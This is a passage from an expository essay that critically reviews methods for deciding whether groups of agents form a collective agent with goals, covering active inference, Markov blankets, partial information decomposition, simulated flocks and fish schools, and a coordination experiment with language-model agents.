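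A reader's review of the essay sketches a small formal test for "collective intent". A decision shows intent if some beliefs and utility make it the single best choice. This excludes constant utilities, which make every choice equally good. In the review's example, two agents can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both choose the toss, each may have a good reason, such as an opponent who would exploit any predictable choice. But the pair has no collective intent, because for any utility over the four possible results, some fixed pair of sides is at least as good as tossing two coins. If both agents choose a definite side, the pair can have collective intent.

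*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) meets the requirement of one type at every level by representing agents as probability distributions over outcomes. It combines them by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities after raising each to a power that reflects the member's weight:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ

The paper also considers agents within agents, where a group can agree with a member but conflict with part of that member. For example, a person may fit well into a productive team even though the part of them that wants to sleep conflicts with the team's goals. The paper proves that any agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents, so the existence of such a split does not show that the parts are agents in their own right. Similarly, a good fit with a constant utility does not show that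 a group is an agent.

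## Defining a group agent by its boundary and its shared information

Investigators can use causal abstraction to test whether a set of members acts as one agent, but they have to choose the members first. Researchers who use active inference, a framework that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, instead look for a statistical boundary between a group and its surroundings. Others measure the information about the world that the members' states carry together but not individually. Both approaches can apply even to flocks and swarms.

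### Free energy and preferences

An active-inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. Suppose a robot at the foot of a ramp cannot see whether the ramp is wet, but can feel its wheels slip. According to its model, the ramp is wet with probability 0.2, and the wheels slip with probability 0.9 on a wet ramp and 0.1 on a dry one. When the wheels slip, Bayes' theorem, the exact rule for updating beliefs, raises the probability that the ramp is wet to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

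Exact updating soon becomes impossible in larger models. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values, where an exact update has to add up 10⁸⁰ terms. An agent can instead start with an approximate belief q and improve it by lowering a quantity called variational free energy:

F[q] = Σₓ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x, y)] = −ln p(y) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x|y)]

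Here x is the hidden state, y is the observation and p is the generative model. The term −ln p(y) is the surprisal, which is larger the less the model expected the observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the exact answer and is zero when they agree. If the robot keeps its probability that the ramp is wet at 0.2, its free energy is 1.86. Raising that probability to 0.69 lowers the free energy to 1.35, the surprisal of slipping wheels.

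Besides changing its belief through perception, an agent can lower free energy by acting to change what it observes. The robot's model assigned a probability of 0.74 to the wheels gripping, so if the robot regains its grip, the surprisal is only 0.30.

An agent that only avoided surprise might do best in a dark room where nothing ever happened. Modellers therefore give agents goals in the form of a preference prior, an expectation of observing the things the agent is supposed to bring about. As Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *As One and Many*, this prior usually cannot change, so the agent can only make it come true by acting. A robot that "expects" to see the crate at the top of the ramp keeps working until it sees it there.

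To plan ahead, the agent compares possible courses of action u by their expected free energy. In the form that Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) use in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, this is

G(u) = −E[ln (p(y|x) / q(y|u))] − E[ln p̂(y)]

The first expectation is the information gain, or how much the agent would learn about the hidden state from its future observations. The second rises as the expected observations become more probable under the preference prior p̂. The agent favours actions with a low G, so a robot that cannot see past the crate may drive to one side and look before it pushes. The version in de Vries defines preferences over hidden states and divides G into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between predicted and preferred states, and ambiguity is high when observations would carry little information about the hidden state.

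### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify probability calculations. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a variant of one of Pearl's examples. A burglar, a cat or a power surge may set off an alarm, and a neighbour called John phones the owner when he hears it. John also has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. If we know the state of the alarm and of John's tinnitus, learning about the burglar, the cat or the power surge doesn't help us predict the call. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the call's Markov blanket. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

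Friston turned the blanket into a boundary between an agent and its environment. The agent has internal states s, such as a robot's map. Outside are external states x, such as the ramp. The blanket between them consists of sensory states y, such as camera readings, and active states u, such as motor commands. Sensory states affect internal states but are not affected by them, and active states stand in the same relation to external states. The defining condition is

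x ⊥ s | (y, u)

Someone who already knows the sensory and active states therefore learns nothing more about the external states from the internal states, or vice versa.

According to Friston's free energy principle, any system that maintains such a boundary can be described as minimising its free energy. The derivation in de Vries assumes that the system and its surroundings follow regular dynamics with random noise, that they have a steady state in which the probability of each condition stays constant, and that a blanket separates them. It follows that the system tends to drift back towards the conditions it usually occupies. Interpreting its internal states as beliefs about the outside world is a further step, which de Vries acknowledges the dynamics do not require.

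### A blanket around several agents

If several agents can share a blanket, the same reasoning makes the group an active-inference agent. This would be convenient for engineers, who could build large systems out of small ones using a single method. The construction in de Vries divides what each member senses, does and is surrounded by into a part that faces its partners and a part that faces the world beyond the team. The team's states are then as follows:

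| Team's states | What they consist of |
|---|---|
| Sensory | Members' observations of the world beyond the team |
| Active | Members' actions on that world |
| External | That world |
| Internal | Members' internal states, and everything through which they observe and influence one another |

The team counts as one active-inference agent under three conditions:

1. Members influence one another only through their blankets. One member's belief leads to a signal, the signal passes through the surroundings they share, and another member observes it and updates its own belief.
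2. Each member's own inference runs faster than the members' influence on one another, so that quick fluctuations average out and a few slowly changing variables describe the team.
3. The team and its surroundings have a steady state.

These conditions are hard to meet. The first is supposed to ensure that the outside world affects the team's interior only through the team's sensory states. Suppose two robots feel each other's movements through the crate they are carrying. The crate is then part of the team's interior, but it also scrapes against a ramp, so the outside acts on the interior directly. De Vries's example of a robot football team has a similar problem. It places passing lanes inside the team and opponents outside, but an opponent can step into a passing lane. De Vries presents the example as a schematic application rather than a derivation, and describes the engineering case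 for active inference as largely unvalidated.

The second condition excludes some of the closest teamwork. Two robots that must lift at the same instant have to respond to each other about as fast as each controls its own motors, so there is no gap between the two timescales. The third condition fits a pair that carries crates up and down all day better than a pair that moves one crate and separates. This may count in its favour, since many philosophers also reserve group agency for lasting organisations. However, Waade and colleagues note that newer versions of the free energy principle, which describe whole paths through time, do not need a steady state.

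Even when a team meets all three conditions, its goal cannot be read directly, because nobody wrote the team's generative model. The designer of each member knows only that member's model. Waade and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had inferred a group's model from its members' activity, and it covered a rather specific case. They propose estimating the group's model from its behaviour, as psychologists do with human subjects, and they try this on simulated agents after building the group's blanket in advance.

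### Too many blankets

One objection is that the theory counts too many things as agents. Bruineberg and colleagues cite work that treats the Earth's climate and the chemical reactions that enzymes speed up as systems with blankets. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg show that a Watt governor performs active inference. This steam-age device uses spinning weights to close a valve as an engine speeds up. Some defenders reply that a system with a blanket is an agent only if it minimises free energy, but the governor does that too. Defenders could accept that governors and planets are simple agents, but then showing that a group of AI systems is an agent would do little to establish whether it could pursue a harmful aim.

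Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that a boundary in a model need not be a boundary in the world. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Friston popularised the second idea with a 2013 simulation in which particles drift through a "primordial soup" and attract or repel their neighbours. He drew a network of which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and identified their blanket, whose particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane.

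According to Bruineberg and colleagues, the ring is unsurprising because the particles are crowded together and the forces between them are short-range. The result also depends on Friston's choices. He included electrochemical forces in the network but ignored mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different network. A group's blanket likewise depends on what is chosen as the interior. If the interior is two robots, the blanket surrounds those two, and adding the operator who directs them makes it larger.

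Their knee-jerk example shows that a Markov blanket can also include something outside an agent's boundary. Neurons in a patient's spine fire either because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. The hammer is another direct cause of the firing, which is the command's direct effect, so it belongs to the command's Markov blanket even though it is clearly not part of the patient's boundary.

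In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same thing. He accepts that his theory uses them to describe what exists, but also that there are many ways to divide nature along its natural boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that Friston's own technical papers apply the free energy principle only to blankets that satisfy extra assumptions about which states influence which, assumptions that Pearl's definition does not contain. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) suggest a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to this, provided that people argue for their position on the continuum rather than assume it.

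The philosopher Wanja Wiese replies instead that many theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment without deriving it, so active inference is no worse off. This is reasonable for a person or a single robot, whose boundary is rarely in dispute. It is less helpful for groups, because the Markov blanket was supposed to settle whether there is a boundary around the members.

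### Agents that remember

In a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl point out that an agent can interact with the world solely through its sensors and actions and still violate the blanket condition. The condition requires any information shared by the internal and external states to be present in the sensory and active states at that moment. Suppose a friend hands you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box but not in anything you currently see or do, so the condition fails.

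A team of robots that remembers where it saw a barrier violates the condition in the same way. This is a serious problem for a theory of group agents, because a group that could not remember its surroundings could hardly carry out a plan. Defenders have pointed out that the condition might hold in the steady state even if it fails for a while after an event. Virgo and colleagues think this is still unrealistic for living things. They propose conditioning on the whole history of sensory and active states:

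xₜ ⊥ sₜ | yₜ, uₜ, yₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂, uₜ₋₂, …

An agent's knowledge can then depend on everything it has ever sensed. This version is much more plausible, but the free energy principle would need a new derivation, because the standard one uses the condition at a single moment.

### Information that no member has alone

A group can have a boundary without knowing anything its members do not. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, addresses the group's knowledge more directly. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is often measured in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to settle a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

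Let I₁ be the information that the first member's state gives about some target, I₂ the information that the second member's state gives, and I₁₂ the information that the two give together. The decomposition divides I₁₂ into redundant information R, which either member could supply, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one could supply, and synergistic information S, which requires both. Maisto and colleagues compute these as

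R = min(I₁, I₂)

U₁ = I₁ − R and U₂ = I₂ − R

S = I₁₂ − R − U₁ − U₂

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A crate with a robot at each end behaves this way, since it tips if only one robot lifts:

| Robot 1 lifts | Robot 2 lifts | Crate tips |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

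Suppose each robot independently lifts half the time. The crate then tips half the time. If we learn whether robot 1 is lifting, the probability that the crate tips is still one half, because it also depends on robot 2. So I₁ is zero, and by the same reasoning I₂ is zero. If we learn what both robots are doing, we know whether the crate tips, so I₁₂ is one bit. The redundant and unique parts are zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

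If the target is whether robot 1 is lifting and the robots always lift together, either robot's state gives the full answer, so the bit is redundant. If they lift independently instead, only robot 1's state gives the answer, so the bit is unique to robot 1.

The formulas can also give positive synergy when the members merely hold separate facts. Suppose robot 1 sees only whether the left lane is clear, robot 2 sees only whether the right lane is clear, and each lane is independently clear half the time. If the target is the state of both lanes, each robot supplies a different bit, so there should be two unique bits. But I₁ and I₂ are each one bit and I₁₂ is two bits, so the formulas give one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information. This happens because the formula for R compares only how much each robot knows, even when they know different things.

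### Synergy that nothing uses

Synergy in a group need not affect the group's behavior. Suppose one robot stores a random bit, and a second stores a bit that differs from it if and only if the left lane is blocked. Only together do the two bits reveal whether the lane is blocked. An outside observer who reads both memories can tell, but if the robots never compare their bits, they will drive into the barrier as often as two robots with no information.

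The tipping crate is an even simpler case. The robots' movements carry information about the tipping because they cause it, not because the robots have detected it. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a group that has detected an event from one that has caused it.

Maisto and colleagues find synergy about a predator's position in a simulated flock. They call this synergy implicit collective knowledge and suggest that it may help explain how quickly the flock reacts, but they did not test whether the flock uses it. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, which holds that any effective controller must embody a model of what it controls. On this view, the flock can be a model of its surroundings even though no bird has one. But the theorem applies to systems that control something effectively, so one would first have to show that the flock controls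 something.

An experimenter could test whether the two robots use the synergy between their bits by replacing one robot's bit with the bit it stored on another, randomly chosen trial. Neither bit was informative on its own, so the swap removes only the joint information. If the pair then drives into the barrier more often, it was using the synergy.

### What a goal or an intention would require

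A blanket justifies attributing a goal to a group only if it is combined with a preference prior that predicts something new. Otherwise, an investigator could choose the preferences after the fact. If the investigator defines the preferred states as those the group usually ends up in, the risk term in the group's expected free energy is zero. Two robots that regularly get stuck at the foot of the ramp would then count as preferring to be stuck. Waade and colleagues require that the group's observations and actions be clearly defined, that a suitable form of model exist for its environment, and that different models predict visibly different behaviour. An investigator who has estimated the group's preferences under these conditions could block its usual route to the outcome, as with the moderation programs, and see whether it finds another.

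Synergy is at best evidence of something like a belief. A group could have perfect joint information about a barrier and be indifferent to hitting it. Supporting a claim that the group has a goal would also require evidence that it uses the information to bring about an outcome that independent tests show it prefers.

Neither measure distinguishes having a goal from having settled on a way to reach it. To show that a group intends to take the left lane, an investigator would need to follow its choices over time and check that it keeps to that lane when the right one becomes slightly better, works out the remaining steps, and reconsiders if the left lane is blocked. This would be evidence only of an intention that belongs to the group as a whole. To show that the members share an intention, the investigator would also have to examine each member for what the chosen theory requires, such as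 Bratman's interlocking plans or Gilbert's joint commitment.

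## Active-inference simulations of joint action and of group agents

The members of a group are easier to examine in a simulation, because the modeller wrote each member's generative model and can read that member's beliefs at every step. Active-inference researchers have built two kinds of simulation. In one, two agents each represent a goal for the pair. In the other, the members have no concept of a group, and the researchers check whether the group as a whole behaves as an agent.

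### Two agents and two buttons

Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, put two agents at opposite ends of a maze that contains a red button and a blue one. The agents win a trial if both end up at the same button. From either end, a central corridor leads to each button in three moves. An agent can also go round the edge of the maze, which takes five.

Each agent keeps track of its own position, its partner's position and the pair's goal. There are four possible goals, which are that both press red, both press blue, the agent presses red and its partner blue, or the reverse. The maze has 21 locations, so there are 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 possible situations. Each agent also plans for both, looking for the best pair of moves, although it can make only its own.

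To infer the goal, an agent assumes that its partner moves efficiently, so a partner close to the red button is probably on its way there. If the partner is at distance d_red from the red button and d_blue from the blue one, its position supports the two buttons to these degrees:

red: c × d_blue / (d_red + d_blue)

blue: c × d_red / (d_red + d_blue)

The factor c is 1 when an agent is evenly divided between two goals, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. Maisto and colleagues use it to make the partner's position less informative to a confident agent.

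If the partner is one step from red and three from blue, its position favours red by 0.75 to 0.25, so an undecided agent with no other evidence would raise its probability for "both red" from 0.5 to 0.75. A partner in the middle of the corridor is equally far from both buttons, so its position is uninformative until its last move.

In the first simulation, neither agent knows more than the other, and each at first assigns a probability of one half to "both red" and one half to "both blue". After each trial, both learn whether they won and carry their beliefs over to the next. The researchers cap the carried-over probability at 0.7 so that the agents can still change their minds. Over 100 runs, the agents' beliefs first drifted apart, as each formed its own guess, and then converged on one button, with chance determining which one. From then on, the pairs succeeded almost every time.

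To test whether the agents could have learned this from winning and losing alone, Maisto and colleagues made positions uninformative about goals but kept the feedback. The agents continued switching between buttons, and their success rate dropped sharply. With the weights used in the model, the agents needed to watch each other to reach agreement, though giving the feedback more weight might have helped.

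In the second simulation, the leader knows that only red wins, while the follower knows only that the buttons must match. If the leader takes the corridor, the follower sees nothing useful until the leader's final step. If the leader takes the longer route around the edge on the red side, its goal is clear early, because that route would make no sense for reaching blue. Leaders strongly favoured the long route during the first five trials. By about the tenth trial, followers were fairly confident, and leaders were most likely to take the corridor. In an experiment that Pezzulo and Dindo published in 2011, people in a similar maze were also likely to take the short route only when they thought their partner had little doubt left.

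The leader signals without an explicit rule to do so. It is sure that its own button is red but considers the follower equally likely to press red or blue, so it has one bit of uncertainty about what the pair will do. Expected free energy, the formula used to choose actions, favours those that reduce uncertainty, and taking the long route reduces the leader's uncertainty by informing the follower. When the researchers removed the uncertainty-reduction term from the formula, leaders signalled less often and pairs took longer to start succeeding.

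However, the designers built in much of the cooperation. They gave both agents a variable for the joint goal, made success depend on their choosing the same button, and let them exchange their positions and moves directly. Agreement on one of the two buttons emerged, as did a leader that would walk two extra steps to get that agreement.

Each agent plans for both of them to press the same button, so the pair comes close to meeting Butterfill's Simple View. It may also meet a tacit version of some of Bratman's conditions, since each agent infers the other's plan and adjusts to it. But nothing corresponds to Gilbert's joint commitment. In some trials the researchers manually switched one agent's belief about which button to press. Agents with weak beliefs tend to follow each other, but after the switch both agents had strong beliefs and stuck to different buttons, so the pair usually failed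 once or a few times before agreeing again. A team with a joint persistent goal would have avoided this, because the agent that gave up the old goal would have told its partner.

### Theory of mind without a shared goal

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) object in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* that partners often have different goals, and that a partner's location does not always reveal its goal. Their agent has no variable for a joint goal. It keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its partner believes, so it can predict that the partner will look for an apple in a place the agent knows is empty.

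To choose a move, the agent builds a tree of possibilities:

1. It works out what its partner is likely to do, given the partner's beliefs and goals.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own view of the world and considers what it could do itself.
3. For each pair of actions, it predicts what it would observe and come to believe.
4. It predicts what its partner would observe and come to believe.
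5. It scores the branches and passes the scores back to the first move.

It can repeat the first four steps to look further ahead. In outline, if a is one of the agent's own actions and b one of its partner's, the calculation is

q(b) ∝ exp(−G_partner(b))

G(a) = Σ_b q(b) G(a, b)

The first line predicts the partner's action from the partner's own preferences. The second scores the agent's action by its expected free energy, averaged over what the partner might do. This score measures outcomes only against the agent's own preferences, so the agent takes account of its partner's preferences without sharing them.

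In one test, two agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to swap places. They can move diagonally, so the quickest route for each is two moves through the central square, but if they meet there they are permanently stuck. Two agents without theory of mind met in the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted that the other would take the centre and went around, which takes at least three moves.

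In the other test, both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and there might be more elsewhere. When neither agent had theory of mind, both went for the known apple and one got nothing. The agent with theory of mind expected competition for that apple, so it assigned a probability of 0.95 to moving the other way, towards a square it knew nothing about, and found an apple there.

Pitliya and colleagues present these simulations as illustrations and report no averages over many runs. Only one agent in each test had theory of mind. It knew its partner's goals in advance and modelled its partner as having no theory of mind. If both agents had this form of theory of mind, each would expect the other to take the central square, so both would go round it. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

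The agents in these tests coordinate, but they do not act jointly in the philosophers' sense. The agent that goes round the centre does so for its own benefit, and would do the same for a rolling barrel whose path it could predict. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gives the agent some concern for its partner by including the partner's expected free energy in the agent's choices.

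### Which ability helps the pair?

*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) had already varied theory of mind and shared goals separately. Two agents look for food on a ring of 60 cells. Each has a private target and one it shares with its partner. One agent senses its surroundings well and the other hardly at all. In some versions, the weak agent has theory of mind and uses its partner's movements to work out its own position. In some, both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

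Theory of mind helped the weak agent find a target faster, but it did not noticeably improve the collective score, because the agents still went to private targets about as often as to the shared one. Ignoring private targets improved the collective score even without theory of mind, and combining the two worked best.

The collective score measures how closely the agents' positions, across many copies of the pair, match a distribution centred on the food. Kaufmann and colleagues chose that distribution, so agents predictably score better once they ignore their private targets. The researchers interpret the improvement as inference by the system as a whole, but the copies never interact, and the system has no sensory or active states. The score therefore measures how well the pairs perform and gives little reason to think that they form a larger agent.

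### One gambler made of many

Waade and colleagues tested their method for estimating a group's model on a three-armed bandit, a gambling machine with three levers. One lever wins with probability 0.8, and the other two each win with probability 0.2.

In the group's Markov blanket, a sensory agent passes the result of each pull, unchanged, to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents. Each internal agent votes for a lever without communicating with the others. An active agent then pulls one lever, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Only the internal agents use active inference.

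The researchers compared how decisive the group and its members are. They measure decisiveness by a parameter α, the action precision. If an agent's planning gives lever a the probability p(a), the agent pulls it with probability

P(a) ∝ p(a)^α

Suppose planning assigns a probability of 0.8 to the best of three levers and 0.1 to each of the others. At α = 0, the agent ignores its planning and pulls the best lever a third of the time. This rises to 59 percent at α = 0.5 and 80 percent at α = 1. As α rises further, the agent almost always pulls the best lever.

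The group had no assigned α, so the researchers recorded its pulls, modelled it as a single agent with the same kind of model as its members, and estimated the α that best explained those pulls. They first tested this method on single agents whose α they knew. The estimates were good between 0 and 1. Above 1, the agents' behaviour was already so regular that the estimates clustered around 2 or 4 regardless of the true value. The researchers therefore kept the members' values, or their average, between 0 and 1.

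| What the researchers changed | The group's α |
|---|---|
| Nothing: identical members, lever chosen in proportion to votes | The same as the members' |
| Members differ in α | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The lever with the most votes always wins | Rises much faster than the members' average, especially in large groups |
| Members want different outcomes | Far below the members' average |

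The first result follows from the voting rule. Choosing in proportion to votes is the same as copying one member at random, so a group of identical members behaves like any one of them. The single-agent model of the countries failed under what is in effect the same random-dictator rule, but here the fitted model only has to predict how often the group pulls each lever.

When members differ in α, the group averages their choices, which is not the same as averaging their α. In the example above, a member with α = 0 pulls the best lever 33 percent of the time and a member with α = 1 pulls it 80 percent of the time, so the group pulls it 57 percent of the time. A single agent with the average α of 0.5 would do so 59 percent of the time, so an observer would estimate the group's α at about 0.46. Waade and colleagues suggest that the shortfall also arises because the way they drew the values put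 more members below the average than above it.

Majority voting removes most of the members' randomness. If 100 members each have an α of 0.5, the best lever gets about 59 votes and each of the others about 21. The best lever therefore wins almost every time, although each member votes for it only 59 percent of the time. In a group of four, a few stray votes can still change the result.

In the last experiment, some members prefer winning and others prefer losing. A perfectly decisive member that prefers winning always votes for the best lever, while one that prefers losing splits its votes evenly between the other two. A group with one of each pulls the best lever half the time, so it looks like a single agent that prefers winning but has an α of only 0.33. Larger groups gave less variable estimates because the two kinds of member were more evenly balanced.

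This experiment also reveals a limit of the method. Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preference between outcomes would pull levers at random, and so look just like an agent with a very low α. A low estimate could therefore mean that the group has no goal, or that it has one and pursues it erratically, as the fitted model assumes.

The experiments show that a group's decisiveness can depend as much on its voting rule as on its members. A majority vote among 100 hesitant programs can produce near-certainty, which a developer who tested them one at a time would not expect. The evidence that the group is an agent is weaker. Waade and colleagues supplied the group's boundary, task and assumed desire to win, and they did not compare their single-agent model with any alternative. The members know the odds from the start and never learn, so the results they receive from the sensory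 agent do not affect their votes. If the levers' odds changed, the group would go on favouring the old lever. The researchers intended the set-up as a simple demonstration and suggest adding learning, communication among members, and boundaries that form by themselves.

### A flock and two predators

Maisto and colleagues simulated a flock whose boundary is meant to form by itself. It has 100 birds, one in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid. Each bird heads in one of four directions and sees the headings of up to eight neighbours. Its generative model gives the most weight to matching those headings, and less to avoiding collisions and staying with the group. The bird's preference prior is that its neighbours will keep their present headings. The birds start with random headings and gradually form larger patches that face the same way, although no bird represents the flock.

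To find the flock's Markov blanket, the researchers count how often each pair of birds shares a heading during the first six steps. Let A_ij be that count for birds i and j. A standard method from graph theory then gives each bird a number y_i, chosen to make

Σ A_ij (y_i − y_j)²

as small as possible, while the numbers average zero and keep a fixed spread. Birds that often share a heading get similar numbers. Those with clearly positive numbers count as the flock's interior and those with clearly negative ones as the outside. The birds nearest zero, typically 10 to 20 percent of them, count as the blanket. A blanket bird is active if it has more ties to the interior and sensory if it has more ties to the outside.

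This procedure would find a blanket in almost any pattern of headings, because some birds are always nearest to zero. It does not test for statistical independence, and a count of shared headings cannot show which birds influence which. The colours in the picture may divide the birds usefully, but they do not establish that the flock has the boundary of an agent.

The researchers then add two predators, each for a single step. One appears at a random place at step 5, when the birds have barely begun to align, and the other at step 35, when a large flock has formed. A bird near a predator becomes stressed and turns at random, and its neighbours then do the same. Stress lasts two steps, after which a bird ignores danger for the next ten. These rules are the same for both predators, and average stress rose and fell in the same way each time.

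Across 468 simulations, alignment kept rising briefly after the first predator before it fell, but after the second it fell sooner and faster. Maisto and colleagues take this as a sign that the flock reacts more quickly once it has formed, and suggest that information may travel through it more efficiently.

A simpler explanation is that an orderly flock has more alignment to lose, so it would lose alignment faster even if information about the predator travelled no faster. Two birds with random headings match a quarter of the time. If 90 percent of neighbouring pairs in an area match beforehand, scattering the birds there lowers the figure by 65 percentage points, compared with 15 points if only 40 percent match. At step 5, birds elsewhere are also still lining up, which can hide the loss for a while.

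The loss of alignment is also weak evidence of a purposeful response. The designers built random turning into every bird as a way to confuse predators. Confusing predators might well save birds' lives, but the simulation doesn't measure survival or escape, and the birds have nowhere to flee because every cell is full. It would make sense to say that the flock was trying to escape if a bird's chance of being caught fell as the flock became better organised, and if the birds found another way to protect themselves when random turning stopped working. Instead, the flock just breaks up, and on Maisto and colleagues' own account, its joint agency dissolves when the predator strikes.

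### What the headings reveal

Maisto and colleagues' main claim concerns the information a flock has about its predator's location. They divided the grid into four quadrants and ran 1,000 simulations. For each of the 4,950 pairs of birds, they calculated how much information the two headings gave about the predator's quadrant at each step. As a chance baseline, they repeated the calculation 500 times with the predator's positions shuffled.

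Averaged over all pairs, unique and redundant information stayed at chance level for both predators. Synergy rose above chance only for the second. It peaked shortly after that predator appeared, declined, and then recovered a little. The average hides some synergy about the first predator between adjacent birds:

| Distance between the birds, in cells | Synergy about first predator | Synergy about second predator |
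|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above chance | Above chance |
| 3 | Not above chance | Above chance |
| 5 | Not above chance | Above chance |
| 7 | Not above chance | Not above chance |

The scattering itself could produce this pattern. If the flock faces a different way in each run, one bird's heading carries no information about the predator. But two birds that face different ways in a nearly uniform flock have probably been disturbed. Suppose two birds in the same quadrant agree 90 percent of the time when the predator is elsewhere and 25 percent of the time when it is in their quadrant. Whether they agree then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the predator's quadrant, all of it synergy. If they agree only 40 percent of the time when the predator is elsewhere, as they might in a flock that is still forming, this falls to about 0.01 bits. The second predator would therefore produce more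 synergy simply because the flock was more aligned when it arrived.

The calculation also represents each bird by its heading alone, which leaves out much of the information a single bird has. It ignores stress, but a bird that has just become stressed carries information on its own about where the predator is. Each bird also sees its neighbours' headings, so either of two adjacent birds has access to their joint information. The synergy between birds three or five cells apart is more interesting, because no single bird can see both headings.

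The results don't show that the flock uses this long-range information. The birds react to nearby headings and nearby stress, which the model supplies to them directly. Swapping the headings of distant birds between runs, as with the two robots' stored bits, would show whether the spread of stress or the birds' later movements depend on the long-range information.

### A school that finds the dark

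Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, notes that the flock study offers informational signs of joint computation without identifying a generative model for the group. Heins proposes such a model for simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish that prefer dim water. No fish can tell which way the water gets darker. Each just slows down in darker water and follows simple rules for staying with its neighbours.

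The differences in speed nevertheless reveal the direction. If θ is the direction and steepness of the darkening, x_i the position of fish i and v_i its speed, then approximately

v_i − v_j = κ θ · (x_i − x_j)

where κ is negative because fish slow down in the dark. Two fish reveal the gradient only along the line between them. A third fish off that line supplies the rest.

Heins combined the speeds of all the fish in a school into a Bayesian estimate of θ and compared its direction with the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.97 for schools of 64 fish but 0.54 for schools of 256, which spread over water where the gradient varies. The local estimates that make up the combined estimate were also overconfident in large schools. With 128 fish, their squared errors were about three times what the model's uncertainty implied. When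 Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the estimates no longer pointed in the right direction.

Unlike the flock study, this one measures whether the group gets something its members prefer. Larger schools spent more time in the dark, and the benefit of size was smaller when Heins switched off the fish's social responses, which is evidence that interaction helps the school find the dark. It is less clear that the school steers by anything like the estimate of θ, because Heins shuffled the speeds only in his calculation, not in the simulated fish, and switching off the social responses removes everything the fish do together. A more direct test would be to shuffle the speeds of the fish themselves, leave their social responses on, and check whether the school still finds the dark.

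## Experiments with small groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents get their habits mostly from training, not from hand-written rules like those Heins gave each simulated fish for responding to its neighbours. Experimenters can change the agents' prompts, feedback or partners and see how the group's behaviour changes. Riedl (2025) did this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to find out when a set of agents becomes more than a collection of individuals.

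### Ten agents and a hidden number

In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each choose a whole number from 0 to 50. They succeed if their numbers add up to a hidden target. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's numbers or find out the size of the group.

Ten agents each choose a whole number, and their total must match a target. If they all reason identically, they will usually fail. With a target of 187, if they all choose 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all then switch to 12, the total is 120, which is too low. Ten identical choices always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 187 only if some agents choose differently from the rest.

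Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and tells the agent to start with the midpoint of the range still possible. The persona prompt adds a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and also tells the agent to think about what others might guess, consider whether they are guessing high or low, and complement them.

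### Three measures and two shuffles

All three measures are based on how well the agents' current guesses predict the next round. Riedl converts each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target, then records only whether that distance is in the upper or lower half of the values.

The first measure, the practical criterion, compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

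Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, and I is mutual information. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information each guess gives separately.

The second measure, emergence capacity, uses partial information decomposition. For every pair of agents, it calculates how much synergistic information their current guesses provide about the pair's next two guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

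The third is a coalition test on sets of three agents. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and G₃ is how much of it goes beyond the best pair:

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

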